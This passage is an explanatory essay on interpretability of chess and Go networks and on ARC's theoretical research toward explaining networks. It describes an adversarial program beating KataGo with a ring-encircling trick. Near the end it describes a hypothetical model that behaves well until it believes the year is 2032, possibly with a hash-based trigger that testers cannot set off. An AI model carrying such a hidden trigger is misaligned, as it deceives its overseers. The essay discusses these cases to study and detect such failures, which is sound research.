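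That is an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, for which Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12. This looks too small, because the usual formula gives at least 0.32 for 8 gains, 3 ties and 2 losses with a total gain of 11 puzzles. The overall improvement is still unlikely to be luck, since a random division of the puzzles would produce a gain this large about 2 percent of the time if the training had done nothing. But almost half of the gain came from the grandmaster who began with no correct answers. For the other three, chance would produce a gain as large as theirs about one time in nine.

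The bigger problem is that the grandmasters had no control group. The student program was also trained on random positions for comparison, but no player studied unrelated AlphaZero games and then took the same final test. The players may have learned only that the answer is often a quiet, surprising move. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility and reply that top players routinely look for such moves. They call the study a proof of concept and list overthinking and differences in puzzle difficulty as other possible influences on the scores.

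One of the puzzles shows what the players could learn from a line of play. A grandmaster chose to develop a bishop to e3. AlphaZero instead played it to g5, where Black could drive it away with the pawn move h6, and then retreated it to e3. The purpose of the detour becomes clear when White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. With Black's pawn on h6, the black king is exposed and the sacrifice leaves White better, but it loses if Black hasn't made that pawn move. A strong player can check this line and see what the detour gained.

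It is much harder to say what this puzzle shares with the others for the same concept. In one of them, White plays a quiet queen move and later sacrifices a pawn in front of the white king. Schut and colleagues suggest that the plans use an opponent's weaknesses to improve White's pieces, but they warn that their descriptions may miss part of the idea. They also examined how the vector relates to known concepts and found links with gaining space and recapturing pieces. The grandmaster who trained on this concept went from solving 0 of 4 puzzles to 2 of 4, and so may have learned something from the examples that nobody has put into words.

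The method also looks for a single concept behind each plan, although a plan may have several. It only finds concepts that can be expressed as a weighted sum, so it misses conditions such as "exactly one of these two features is present". The final puzzles are new to the players, so the test comes close to testing whether a player understands the concept. But agreeing with AlphaZero more often doesn't show that a player uses the same concept, and Schut and colleagues didn't test whether the players won more games afterwards.

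### What researchers have found inside game networks

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) found that they could accurately predict many familiar chess concepts from the numbers inside the trained network, even though AlphaZero's training had not rewarded it for resembling people. A second method, which used no human labels, also found patterns that people could interpret. Many of the concepts became predictable at about the same time in training as AlphaZero's knowledge of openings developed rapidly.

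This explains some of what the network records about a position, but not how it uses that information. A researcher may be able to read king safety from a layer even if later layers don't use it to rate moves. To test whether a part of the network matters, researchers have to change it and see whether the output changes.

Researchers have explained how a superhuman Go program judges one tactic, the ladder. In a ladder, one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board, threatening to capture it on every move. A single stone near the opposite corner can decide whether the chase succeeds. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* examines Leela Zero, an open-source Go program, and identifies a very small set of components that cause the network's judgment of ladders. It also finds that the network uses the top edge of the board to store information about passing, and checkerboard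 patterns to store information about who is winning, which no player would guess from the moves.

In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues looked for planning in Leela Chess Zero's network. They ran the network without its search on puzzles that require a sequence of moves. They copied the numbers for one square from a run on a slightly altered position into the run on the original, and measured how much the network's preference for the correct move fell. The square where the player's following move would land was unusually important, even though that move was two turns away. A simple readout also predicted the later move with 92 percent accuracy.

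The network therefore does some looking ahead within a single evaluation. This helps explain its first suggestions in tactical positions where one line stands out, which is the kind of puzzle Jenner and colleagues chose. It doesn't explain quiet moves whose benefits appear much later, or moves that Leela finds only by searching.

In 2025, Diogo Cruz extended the analysis and found information in the network about positions up to seven moves ahead, as well as signs that it considers alternative lines. How far ahead it looked varied greatly between positions. In the same year, Elias Sandmann, Sebastian Lapuschkin and Wojciech Samek read out a move from each layer of the network. The later layers played better overall, but in some puzzles an early layer gave the right move and a later one gave a different move. An explanation based on an early layer can therefore explain a move the network doesn't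 play.

Other researchers looked for six human concepts in a 270-million-parameter chess transformer that plays without search. Some, such as control of the center, could be identified from the early layers with up to 85 percent accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50 to 65 percent in the deeper layers. It also dropped by 10 to 20 percent on positions from Chess960, a version of chess with shuffled starting positions. If the results hold for other networks, human concepts fit the way these networks represent the board better than they fit the calculations that decide the move.

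### How Go professionals improved

Professional Go players have learned from programs without these explanations. Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim, Bas van Opheusden and Thomas Griffiths (2023) used a Go program to grade more than 5.8 million moves that professionals had played between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the moves changed little for decades, then rose clearly after AlphaGo's victory. Players also began to make more moves that nobody had made before in the same situation, and these new moves got better over time.

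Sukwoong Choi, Hyo Kang, Namil Kim and Junsik Kim compared 749,190 moves from before and after a strong program became available to the public. The players made fewer and smaller mistakes afterwards, and the improvement was greatest early in the game. The gains were larger for younger players and for players in countries with better access to the programs.

The programs gave these players moves, winning chances and lines of play, but no reasons. One idea the players adopted was to invade a corner very early, at the point on the third line from both edges. Earlier teachers had discouraged this because it gives the opponent a strong wall facing the center. A player could see that a program ranked the invasion above other moves, try different replies to it, and gradually learn when the wall was worth less than people had thought.

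Memorisation could explain part of the improvement. Openings are the easiest part of the game to memorise, and a player who copies a program's opening will score well when another program grades the moves. The new moves don't prove that the player understands them, since a player can copy a move that no human has played before. A better test of understanding would use only positions the player had never studied with a program.

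Still, a professional can't memorise a reply to everything an opponent might do, so anyone who uses a program's opening successfully has to handle positions outside the memorised lines. The gains are therefore reasonable evidence that experts can improve their judgment through examples and quick feedback, but they don't show whether the players' new judgment resembles the program's.

### A sound reason that is not the program's reason

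KataGo, a Go program, can play better than any human and still lose to a weak opponent. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit KataGo and reported in 2022 that it could reliably win. An improved version won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The opposing program was a poor player in general, and amateurs could beat it.

The opposing program's best-known trick uses the rule for capturing stones. A connected group stays on the board as long as it touches at least one empty point. The program first lets KataGo form a ring around some of the program's stones, then slowly surrounds that ring from outside. KataGo usually doesn't respond until it is too late to save the ring. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play.

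Suppose KataGo leaves a group alone and plays elsewhere in an ordinary game. A commentator might say that the group is safe, so the best move is the largest one somewhere else. A professional can check both claims, and they may be correct. But KataGo doesn't always determine safety the way the professional does. Whatever it computes agrees with the professional's judgment in ordinary positions, but in ring positions it often fails to detect that the ring is in danger.

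The commentator has explained why the move is good but not why KataGo chose it. That is enough for someone who wants to play better Go. But predicting when KataGo will fail requires knowing why it chooses its moves, and thousands of correct comments on ordinary games wouldn't have explained that.

The opposing program found the error by learning from the results of its games, and people worked out the pattern afterwards by watching, all without an explanation of the network. One conjecture is that the network adds up a group's empty points by passing information from stone to stone and counts wrongly when the stones form a loop. In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tried several ways to make Go programs resistant, including training them on such positions, but new opponents found ways to beat every version.

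### Knowing everything the best program knows

A year before the ring trick became known, a researcher set a challenge that would have required people to foresee it. The aim is to understand everything about Go that the best available program has learned. Someone who succeeds should be able to predict, without testing, how the program will respond to an unusual strategy, such as an opponent who copies every move, and to write a new program that plays the same way without copying the network's numbers. The challenge always applies to the best current program, so researchers would have to keep up as programs improve.

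Go suits the challenge because its programs plan ahead and people already have some theory of the game, including exact methods for the late endgame. Critics replied that much of a program's knowledge may not be compressible. A network might evaluate positions by adding up 20,000 features with different weights, and the only reason for those weights may be that they predict the winner. A person could read them all in a week, at ten seconds a weight and eight hours a day, but couldn't use them during a game.

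Some of a program's moves also depend on its random seed, so nobody can work them out from general principles. A fair version of the challenge would have to exclude these moves, like the tie-breaks in perfect chess.

The longest dispute was about the word "know". A program could contain only the rules of Go and an instruction to train a network for a million years before its first move. A beginner knows more about Go than this program does before training, but once trained it may play better than anything that exists today. If the program's knowledge includes everything it could eventually compute, a person can't acquire it by reading the program's few pages.

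One answer is to ask what the program knows at a particular time. Before training, it knows almost nothing, and the challenge concerns the trained network. Another proposal is that knowing something means having a model of the world from which it can easily be extracted. On this view, a standard method for sorting a list sorts without knowing anything about sorting. But "easily" again depends on the amount of computation. A trained network outputs its score in one pass, while extracting the move it would choose after a million simulations takes far longer.

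We could, for example, count only what the program can output within a minute. The person might have an hour, with notes and a computer program they had written themselves. Without some restriction on the notes, they could pass the test by running a copy of the network, without understanding it. Requiring them to predict every move unaided would be too strict, since they would have to reproduce even the program's mistakes and arbitrary choices.

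Other versions are less demanding. In one, a question-answering system would correctly explain any single move or principle on request, so nobody would have to hold all the answers in mind at once. A checker could test some of its answers through debate if the questions were precise enough. In another, researchers would try to turn the program's knowledge into a one-year course for professionals, leaving out whatever doesn't help them play. The grandmaster study resembles a few lessons from such a course. Neither version would necessarily have revealed the ring trick, because someone would have had to ask about rings or include them in a lesson.

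### What would count as explaining a Go move

Philosophers disagree about what counts as an explanation, and how good an answer is depends on the theory. If an explanation has to derive an event from general laws, then the network's weights, the rules of arithmetic and the position on the board explain every move completely. If it has to identify what made a difference, most of the weights are irrelevant, and the few components that control how Leela Zero evaluates ladders explain more. If it has to bring many cases under a few patterns, the nim-sum is an excellent explanation of Nim, but nobody has anything comparable for Go. If it has to answer a particular person's question, showing that one alternative move fails may be enough.

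A philosophical comparison of such theories concludes that Go is harder to explain than many other domains, and that a Go program is unlikely to satisfy four widely used principles of explainable AI. The principles are that a system should give reasons for its outputs, that the user should be able to understand the reasons, that the reasons should reflect how the system really works, and that the system should recognise when it is beyond its limits.

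KataGo's standard output of scores and lines gives a player some support for a move, and a strong player can often make sense of it. But the selected lines may not reflect the network's reasons. KataGo clearly failed the fourth principle against the ring trick, because it kept estimating a high chance of winning in positions it had misjudged. The pessimism is reasonable for a system that has to meet all four principles on every move, but partial success on easier moves is still useful to players.

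Language models can now turn a chess engine's output into sentences. Without an engine, they write fluent comments on chess but often get the position wrong. Jaechang Kim and colleagues (2024) therefore combined the two. They extracted familiar concepts from the engine's network, selected the ones most relevant to the move, and gave them to the language model together with the engine's analysis. Human judges found the resulting comments accurate, informative and fluent.

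This makes the comment more likely to be accurate about the position. But the language model can only choose among concepts that people have already named, so it will describe an unfamiliar idea in familiar terms. It also has no more information than the reader about how the network used those concepts. A comment about king safety may be correct about the position even if king safety did not influence the move.

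If a comment on an engine's move cites king safety as the reason, researchers can test that explanation by changing the numbers that represent king safety inside the network, leaving everything else as it was, and seeing which move the engine chooses. If it chooses the same move for every setting, king safety probably wasn't the reason.

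## Whether trained networks must contain a readable explanation

Changing the numbers inside a network can test a proposed explanation, but if the explanation fails, we still don't know whether a better one exists. Some researchers expect that people can understand everything important a well-trained network has learned. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI safety, expects complete explanations to exist but doubts that people could read them. A more pessimistic view is that some of what a network does has no structure, so no description of it would be much shorter than the network's own numbers.

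### Explanatory optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the concepts a network uses with those people have. People may lack some of the network's concepts only because nobody has taught them yet. Other concepts, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, might be impossible to put into human terms, however good the teaching. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism denies that alien concepts play any large part in a network's behavior.

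In the strong version, people can understand everything important to the system's behavior, and in the weak version, most of it. Researchers might measure "most" by how much of the variation in the network's outputs they can account for. Both versions cover only systems that contain "implicit explanatory knowledge" and belong to some "explanatory complexity class". Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave the definition of this class to future work. Until someone defines it, a defender of either version can dismiss any counterexample by claiming that the network falls outside the class.

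The strong version of the principle also allows people as much time as they need, along with notes, software and well-written explanations, which is far more than a checker has. With unlimited time and paper, a person could do every multiplication in AlphaZero's network by hand, but this would only produce a trace of the network's calculations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hope that some minds can understand any explanation in the same class, just as any general-purpose computer can imitate any other. Getting from imitation to understanding takes a separate argument, and they acknowledge that they don't argue for the truth of the principle.

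Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue for a narrower claim, that networks which generalise contain explanations. They adapt the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science. Satellite navigation relies on the theory of relativity, and its accuracy would be a miracle if the theory were far from the truth. Similarly, a network's accuracy on cases outside its training data would be a miracle if nothing inside the network corresponded to real features of those cases. They also apply the argument to researchers' explanations of networks. If an explanation correctly predicts the numbers in each layer, even after an experimenter has altered some of them, it is probably close to the network's own algorithm.

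Neel Nanda and colleagues found an explanation of this kind in 2023. They had trained a small network to add numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. The network turns each number into angles, as if it were an hour on a clock with 113 hours, and adds the angles with school trigonometry:

cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that this explanation may well match the network's own steps, but that some other published explanations fit less closely.

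The no-miracles argument makes it likely that a network's success has a cause inside the network, but people may still be unable to understand it. The network may also use something that only resembles the right concept. KataGo's results in ordinary games would have suggested that it could tell which groups are safe, but it failed to do so when an opponent surrounded a ring-shaped group. The argument doesn't apply to a network that has memorised the coin-tossed maze, because such a network makes no correct predictions about new junctions.

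Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the algorithms inside trained networks, depends on at least the weak version. If most of the important concepts were alien, researchers could locate them and measure their effects but never understand them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore think researchers should consider changing direction if someone makes a convincing case against the weak version.

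Such a case might start with a concept that strongly affects a network's choices and that another network quickly learns from examples. If skilled people still couldn't apply it after months of good teaching, that would be evidence that the concept is alien, though never conclusive evidence, because a better teacher might succeed. The four grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts improved, which is weak evidence in the other direction.

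### Coincidences that call for a reason

The Alignment Research Center's case for explanations doesn't depend on what people can understand. Its paper *A computational no-coincidence principle* starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's proposal that whenever an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, if 11 percent of the digits of π were threes instead of the expected 10 percent, mathematicians would be sure there was a reason, even if nobody could prove it.

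A trained network is a mathematical object whose success would be an outrageous coincidence if its weights were random. For example, a Go network with random weights plays terribly. ARC therefore expects something in a trained network's structure to explain its success in full detail.

ARC used reversible circuits to make this belief precise. Each gate in these circuits has as many outputs as inputs, and its outputs determine its inputs. A reversible circuit C that turns 3n bits into 3n bits has property P if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that also ends in n zeros.

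If a circuit scrambles its input thoroughly, this is extremely unlikely to happen by chance. If n is 10, the circuit has 30 bits, and 2^20 inputs end in ten zeros. Each has about a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,024 such outputs. The chance of getting none is about 1 in 10^445. For general n, it is roughly e^(−2^n).

Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. If a circuit flips every bit, for example, an input that ends in zeros always gives an output that ends in ones. ARC conjectures that there is always a reason and that somebody could write it down briefly. In exact form, the computational no-coincidence conjecture claims that there is an algorithm V that runs in polynomial time, takes a circuit C and a string of advice π, and meets two conditions:

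1. For every circuit C with property P, there is some advice π, of length polynomial in the size of C, for which V(C, π) = 1.
2. For 99 percent of random reversible circuits, no such advice exists.

ARC suggests building a random circuit from n² layers of n gates, where each gate is drawn from the 8! = 40,320 reversible three-bit gates.

An earlier version used circuits that output 1 for every input. ARC dropped it partly because V could try a few random inputs, without any advice. This doesn't work for property P when n is large. If n is 100, only about one in 2^100 of the relevant inputs to a random circuit would show that it lacks the property, and nobody could find one by trying inputs at random.

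An explanation in ARC's sense only has to show that a property would be unsurprising, not prove that it holds. Suppose n is 10 again and the circuit leaves the first ten bits unchanged while scrambling the other twenty. The inputs that end in ten zeros then give the scrambled part only 1,024 different values, each with a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that ends in ten zeros. The chance of property P is now about 37 percent. Circuits of this kind may have no further structure that separates those with the property from those without it, so V has to accept them all and will be wrong about most.

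If a verifier were never wrong about circuits without the property, NP would equal coNP, which few complexity theorists expect. Roughly, this would mean that if every yes answer to a type of problem has a short certificate, every no answer has one too. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, under an extra assumption, the conjecture would allow verifiers whose error rate on such circuits is as close to zero as we like, although checking may become extremely slow. The post leans towards the conjecture being false but points out that disproving it would be very hard, because a disproof would also show that P ≠ NP.

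ARC also suspects that the conjecture, if true, can't be proved from the usual axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has property P by pure luck. ARC says a disproof might make it give up its belief that networks are explainable and change its research direction. But it concedes that the conjecture could be true or false for reasons unrelated to explanations.

The conjecture concerns circuits rather than neural networks. In 2025, John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson looked for networks that could play the same part. We can only call a property a coincidence if we know how likely it is by chance, which is easiest to work out if a random network's outputs for different inputs are almost independent. Dunbar and Aaronson proved that, for very wide random networks with a natural choice of settings, this happens exactly when the activation function σ, which each neuron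 applies to its input, is nonlinear and satisfies

E[σ(z)] = 0,

where z follows the standard bell curve. The common function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, fails this test because its average is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Subtracting 0.399 from every output fixes the problem. Their theorem gives the conjecture a natural setting among neural networks, but it doesn't tell us whether the conjecture is true there.

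### Predicting behavior without sampling it

The Alignment Research Center also wants to estimate how often a network does something too rare to show up in tests, a more practical goal described in *Competing with sampling*.

Suppose a disaster happens only if three conditions hold at once, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a disaster is

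10⁻⁶ · 10⁻⁶ · 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

It would take about 10^18 runs on random inputs to estimate the probability that all three conditions hold. Someone who knew about the conditions could instead estimate each one's probability separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results. This is valid only if the conditions are independent. If one condition always brings about the other two, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than that product.

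ARC believes that knowledge of a network's structure can always do at least as well as random tests. The matching sampling principle states this for a network M with parameters θ, whose output depends on a context c and a random input x. For a chess network, c could be a starting position and x the random choices of an opponent, and the average output could be the network's winning rate from that position. The principle claims that for every type of network there is an estimator G, and for every θ an explanation π at most a constant factor longer than θ, such that for every tolerance ε:

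1. G takes at most a constant factor longer than 1/ε² runs of the network.
2. G's error is no larger than that of an average over 1/ε² random runs:

   E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x M(c, x)].

3. G is mechanistic, meaning that it deduces its estimate from the structure of the network.

With ε = 0.1, the estimator would have to predict the winning rate from a random position as accurately as someone who had played 100 games from there, in about the same time. The random contexts prevent π from simply containing the answer, as it could if there were only one question.

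ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic" but gives an example. Suppose an explanation suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on a hundred sampled inputs. Someone relying on the samples would conclude that the average is about 1. A mechanistic estimator would count only those hundred inputs and return 100/2^n, where n is the number of input bits, because the explanation gives no structural reason to expect the same output elsewhere.

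None of this would help a person read the network. ARC expects that the explanation may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible, and intends for a program to use it. Someone might learn from the estimate how often a chess program wins, but they wouldn't get a shorter rule or any help judging a new position.

### Results for random networks

ARC has reached its goal for one class of networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, May 2026) studies networks whose layers alternate between weighted sums and an activation function. The weights are random but known, and the task is to find the average output over random inputs.

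We can calculate a single neuron's average output without sampling. If the input to a ReLU neuron follows the standard bell curve, its average output is 0.399. For a whole network, Wu and colleagues work forwards from the first layer and track the cumulants of the neurons' outputs. The first cumulants are the averages, the second are the variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure how the outputs depart from a bell curve.

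One run of a network of width n takes about n² operations per layer. Sampling needs about 1/ε² runs for an error of ε, or about n²/ε² operations. Wu and colleagues prove that their best method needs about n/ε². The proof requires a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions and a sufficiently small ε. In experiments on ReLU networks with four hidden layers and a width of 256, the method sometimes needed less than a hundredth as many operations as sampling for the same accuracy.

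The method did even better on rare events. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that it sometimes came within 30 percent of the true probability of events a hundred times too rare for sampling to find with the same number of operations. However, it often took longer than sampling to run, because nobody had optimised the code for the hardware.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has used related methods on random logic formulas and random matrices (*Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*). It has also launched a contest, with at least $100,000 in prizes, to improve its estimates for random networks (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*).

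These networks have not been trained. After training, a few of the higher cumulants may matter a great deal, and a program can't track them all. In a layer of 256 neurons, there are about 175 million ways to choose four different neurons. ARC hopes that advice updated with each step of training could show which cumulants to track. One idea is to use a compressed description of the weights as the advice, but ARC doubts that this would work as stated. If the network began by putting its weights through a function that is hard to reverse, a compressed description of the weights might give little information about the result.

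Earlier tests on trained networks were less encouraging. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) compares ways to estimate how often a language model with one to four layers would rate a particular word fragment as the most likely continuation, when this happened less than once in 100,000 inputs. Methods that used the model's internal numbers beat plain sampling, but searching for inputs that made the event more likely worked best.

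The matching sampling principle would be doubtful if sampling kept outperforming mechanistic methods on trained networks, no matter how much effort went into improving those methods. ARC considers recurrent networks, which reuse the same weights at every step, a particularly difficult case even when the weights are random, because they can in principle run any program. But no failure could strictly refute the principle until "mechanistic" is defined.

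### An objection from a former colleague

A researcher who left ARC in January 2025 raised a different problem. The language model GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words often appear together in its training data. The reasons they appear together lie in American history, not in the network. ARC would have to treat such facts as given, but it couldn't treat "the model behaves well when asked to" as given, since that is the kind of fact it most wants to explain. The researcher saw no clear way to decide which facts ARC could treat as given.

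An automated search for explanations could also look for a deeper explanation than the model has learned. Suppose a model has learned separately that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth. A search that rewarded the best explanation might use all its resources rediscovering gravity, which the model never learned. The researcher said that people at ARC usually gave their full plan a 10 to 20 percent chance of success, and that the researcher's own estimate was much lower.

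ARC's 2026 reply was more ambitious than its earlier position. ARC now aims to explain everything in a system that consists only of computation, and it accepts facts without explanation only if they come from outside data. The explanation no longer needs to include unimportant details, because the estimator can work them out when a question requires them.

This reply suits board games better than language. A program that learns chess from its own games has no outside data. ARC says it should be able to predict how much losing a queen lowers a network's chance of beating a given opponent, more accurately than playing out some games would. Nobody has done this yet for a strong chess network.

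### Behavior with no structure to find

Even on ARC's view, some facts about a network have no explanation. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49 percent of its inputs, and only the first ten bits affect the output. We can explain why the other 90 bits don't matter, which leaves 1,024 cases, of which about 502 give a 1. If each case were decided by a coin toss, a result this far from 512 would be normal, so there is nothing to explain, and the only way to find the number is to check the cases.

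Strong networks might contain many patternless facts, like the 20,000 weights that critics imagined in a Go program. Research on compact proofs shows that even small irregularities can cause serious problems for such proofs.

In 2024, Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues tried to prove how accurate a network is without running it on every input. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest number from a short list. With lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, and the simplest proof is to run the network on all of them. The network works by giving most weight to the largest number on the list and then copying it, and a shorter proof can use this explanation. To show that larger numbers get more weight, one can compare the numbers in pairs, of which there are only 4,096.

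Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. The shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and more faithful explanations gave stronger guarantees. But the weights never matched the explanation exactly, and the remaining differences had no apparent pattern.

Suppose the right answer is ahead of its closest rival by 1 point, and a thousand leftover terms each add or subtract 0.01. If the signs are unrelated, most of the terms cancel and the total is typically about 0.3, so the right answer still wins. A short proof can't assume that the terms cancel, so it has to allow for a total of 10 points against the right answer, which would overturn it. Adding up the actual terms would settle the matter but lengthen the proof. In a network with several layers, these allowances build up from layer to layer, and Gross and colleagues call such compounding errors a key challenge.

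An estimator like ARC's could treat the thousand signs as independent and accept the figure of 0.3. Assuming independence makes its explanations shorter than proofs, but the estimate can be wrong if the signs are related in a way nobody has noticed.

A lack of visible structure may only mean that researchers haven't found it. In 2024, Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi, Jacob Drori and Jason Gross studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 pairs. Earlier explanations of such networks had not led to any useful guarantee of accuracy. The four researchers found structure that those explanations had missed and used it in a proof that runs three times faster than checking every pair. The proof guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks. In the rest, something was still not explained well enough.

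More discoveries like this would be evidence that the unexplained parts of a network have structure, especially if short proofs could guarantee accuracy close to the network's true accuracy. Showing that those parts have no structure is harder, because by Chaitin's theorem nobody can prove that a large enough set of weights has no shorter description.

Researchers can at least test whether the unexplained leftovers in a network matter by replacing them with random numbers of the same typical size. If the network plays just as well, their exact values were as unimportant as coin tosses between equally good moves in perfect chess, and we lose little by not explaining them. If it plays worse, the leftovers contained something useful, which could be memorised facts or structure nobody has recognised.

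### Finding an explanation that exists

An explanation can exist without anyone being able to find it. For example, someone could start with a circuit that flips every bit and repeatedly replace small groups of gates with equivalent ones until the circuit looks random. The list of replacements is good advice for ARC's verifier, which can check them one at a time. But another person who sees only the final circuit may have no practical way to recover the list.

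Researchers who study neural networks often look for a circuit in another sense, a part of the network that produces some behavior by itself. One such task is to find the smallest set of neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on a particular input. With 40 neurons, there are about 1.1 trillion possible sets. In 2024, Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved that many tasks of this type are intractable, which means that no method can solve them quickly for every network unless widely held assumptions in complexity theory are false. Many remain intractable even when an approximate answer is enough.

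Less demanding tasks can be easy, such as finding a set of neurons that gives the right output and includes at least one neuron it can't do without. We can list the neurons in any order and switch them off from the top. The output is right with all neurons on, and we assume it is wrong with all of them off, so at some point switching off one more neuron must make it wrong. We can find such a point among 1,000 neurons in about ten tests by repeatedly halving the range. The neurons still on just before that point form the set we want, but hundreds of them may contribute nothing, so the set explains much less than the smallest one would.

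The hardness results concern the worst case. To prove them, researchers translate hard logic puzzles into networks, so that finding the smallest circuit would also solve the puzzle. Training, by contrast, reaches only networks that a long series of small improvements can produce, and these may be much easier to analyse. Similarly, computer programs routinely solve large logic puzzles from industry, although the general problem is intractable.

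Someone who trains a network can also use information from the training process, not just the finished weights. ARC has a second version of the matching sampling principle, in which a program builds the explanation while the network trains and takes at most a constant factor longer than the training. The program can use information about how each part of the network formed. In the scrambled circuit example, this would be like watching the replacements as they happen.

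Yet training might sometimes produce a hard case. Hilton describes a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers who forge newspapers from that year may never make them convincing enough. A trigger could also depend on a hash function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, so nobody could construct an input that sets it off. Someone who examined the model's internals might still find the place where its behavior changes.

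Nobody has shown that ordinary training produces such functions without deliberate design. Zhou and Riis's small networks couldn't learn parity on seven heaps, which suggests that computations of this kind are hard to reach through small improvements. Larger networks may behave differently. Useful evidence would come from measuring how the work needed to find an explanation increases with the size of a trained network, but the networks explained almost completely so far do little more than modular addition or picking the largest number from a list.
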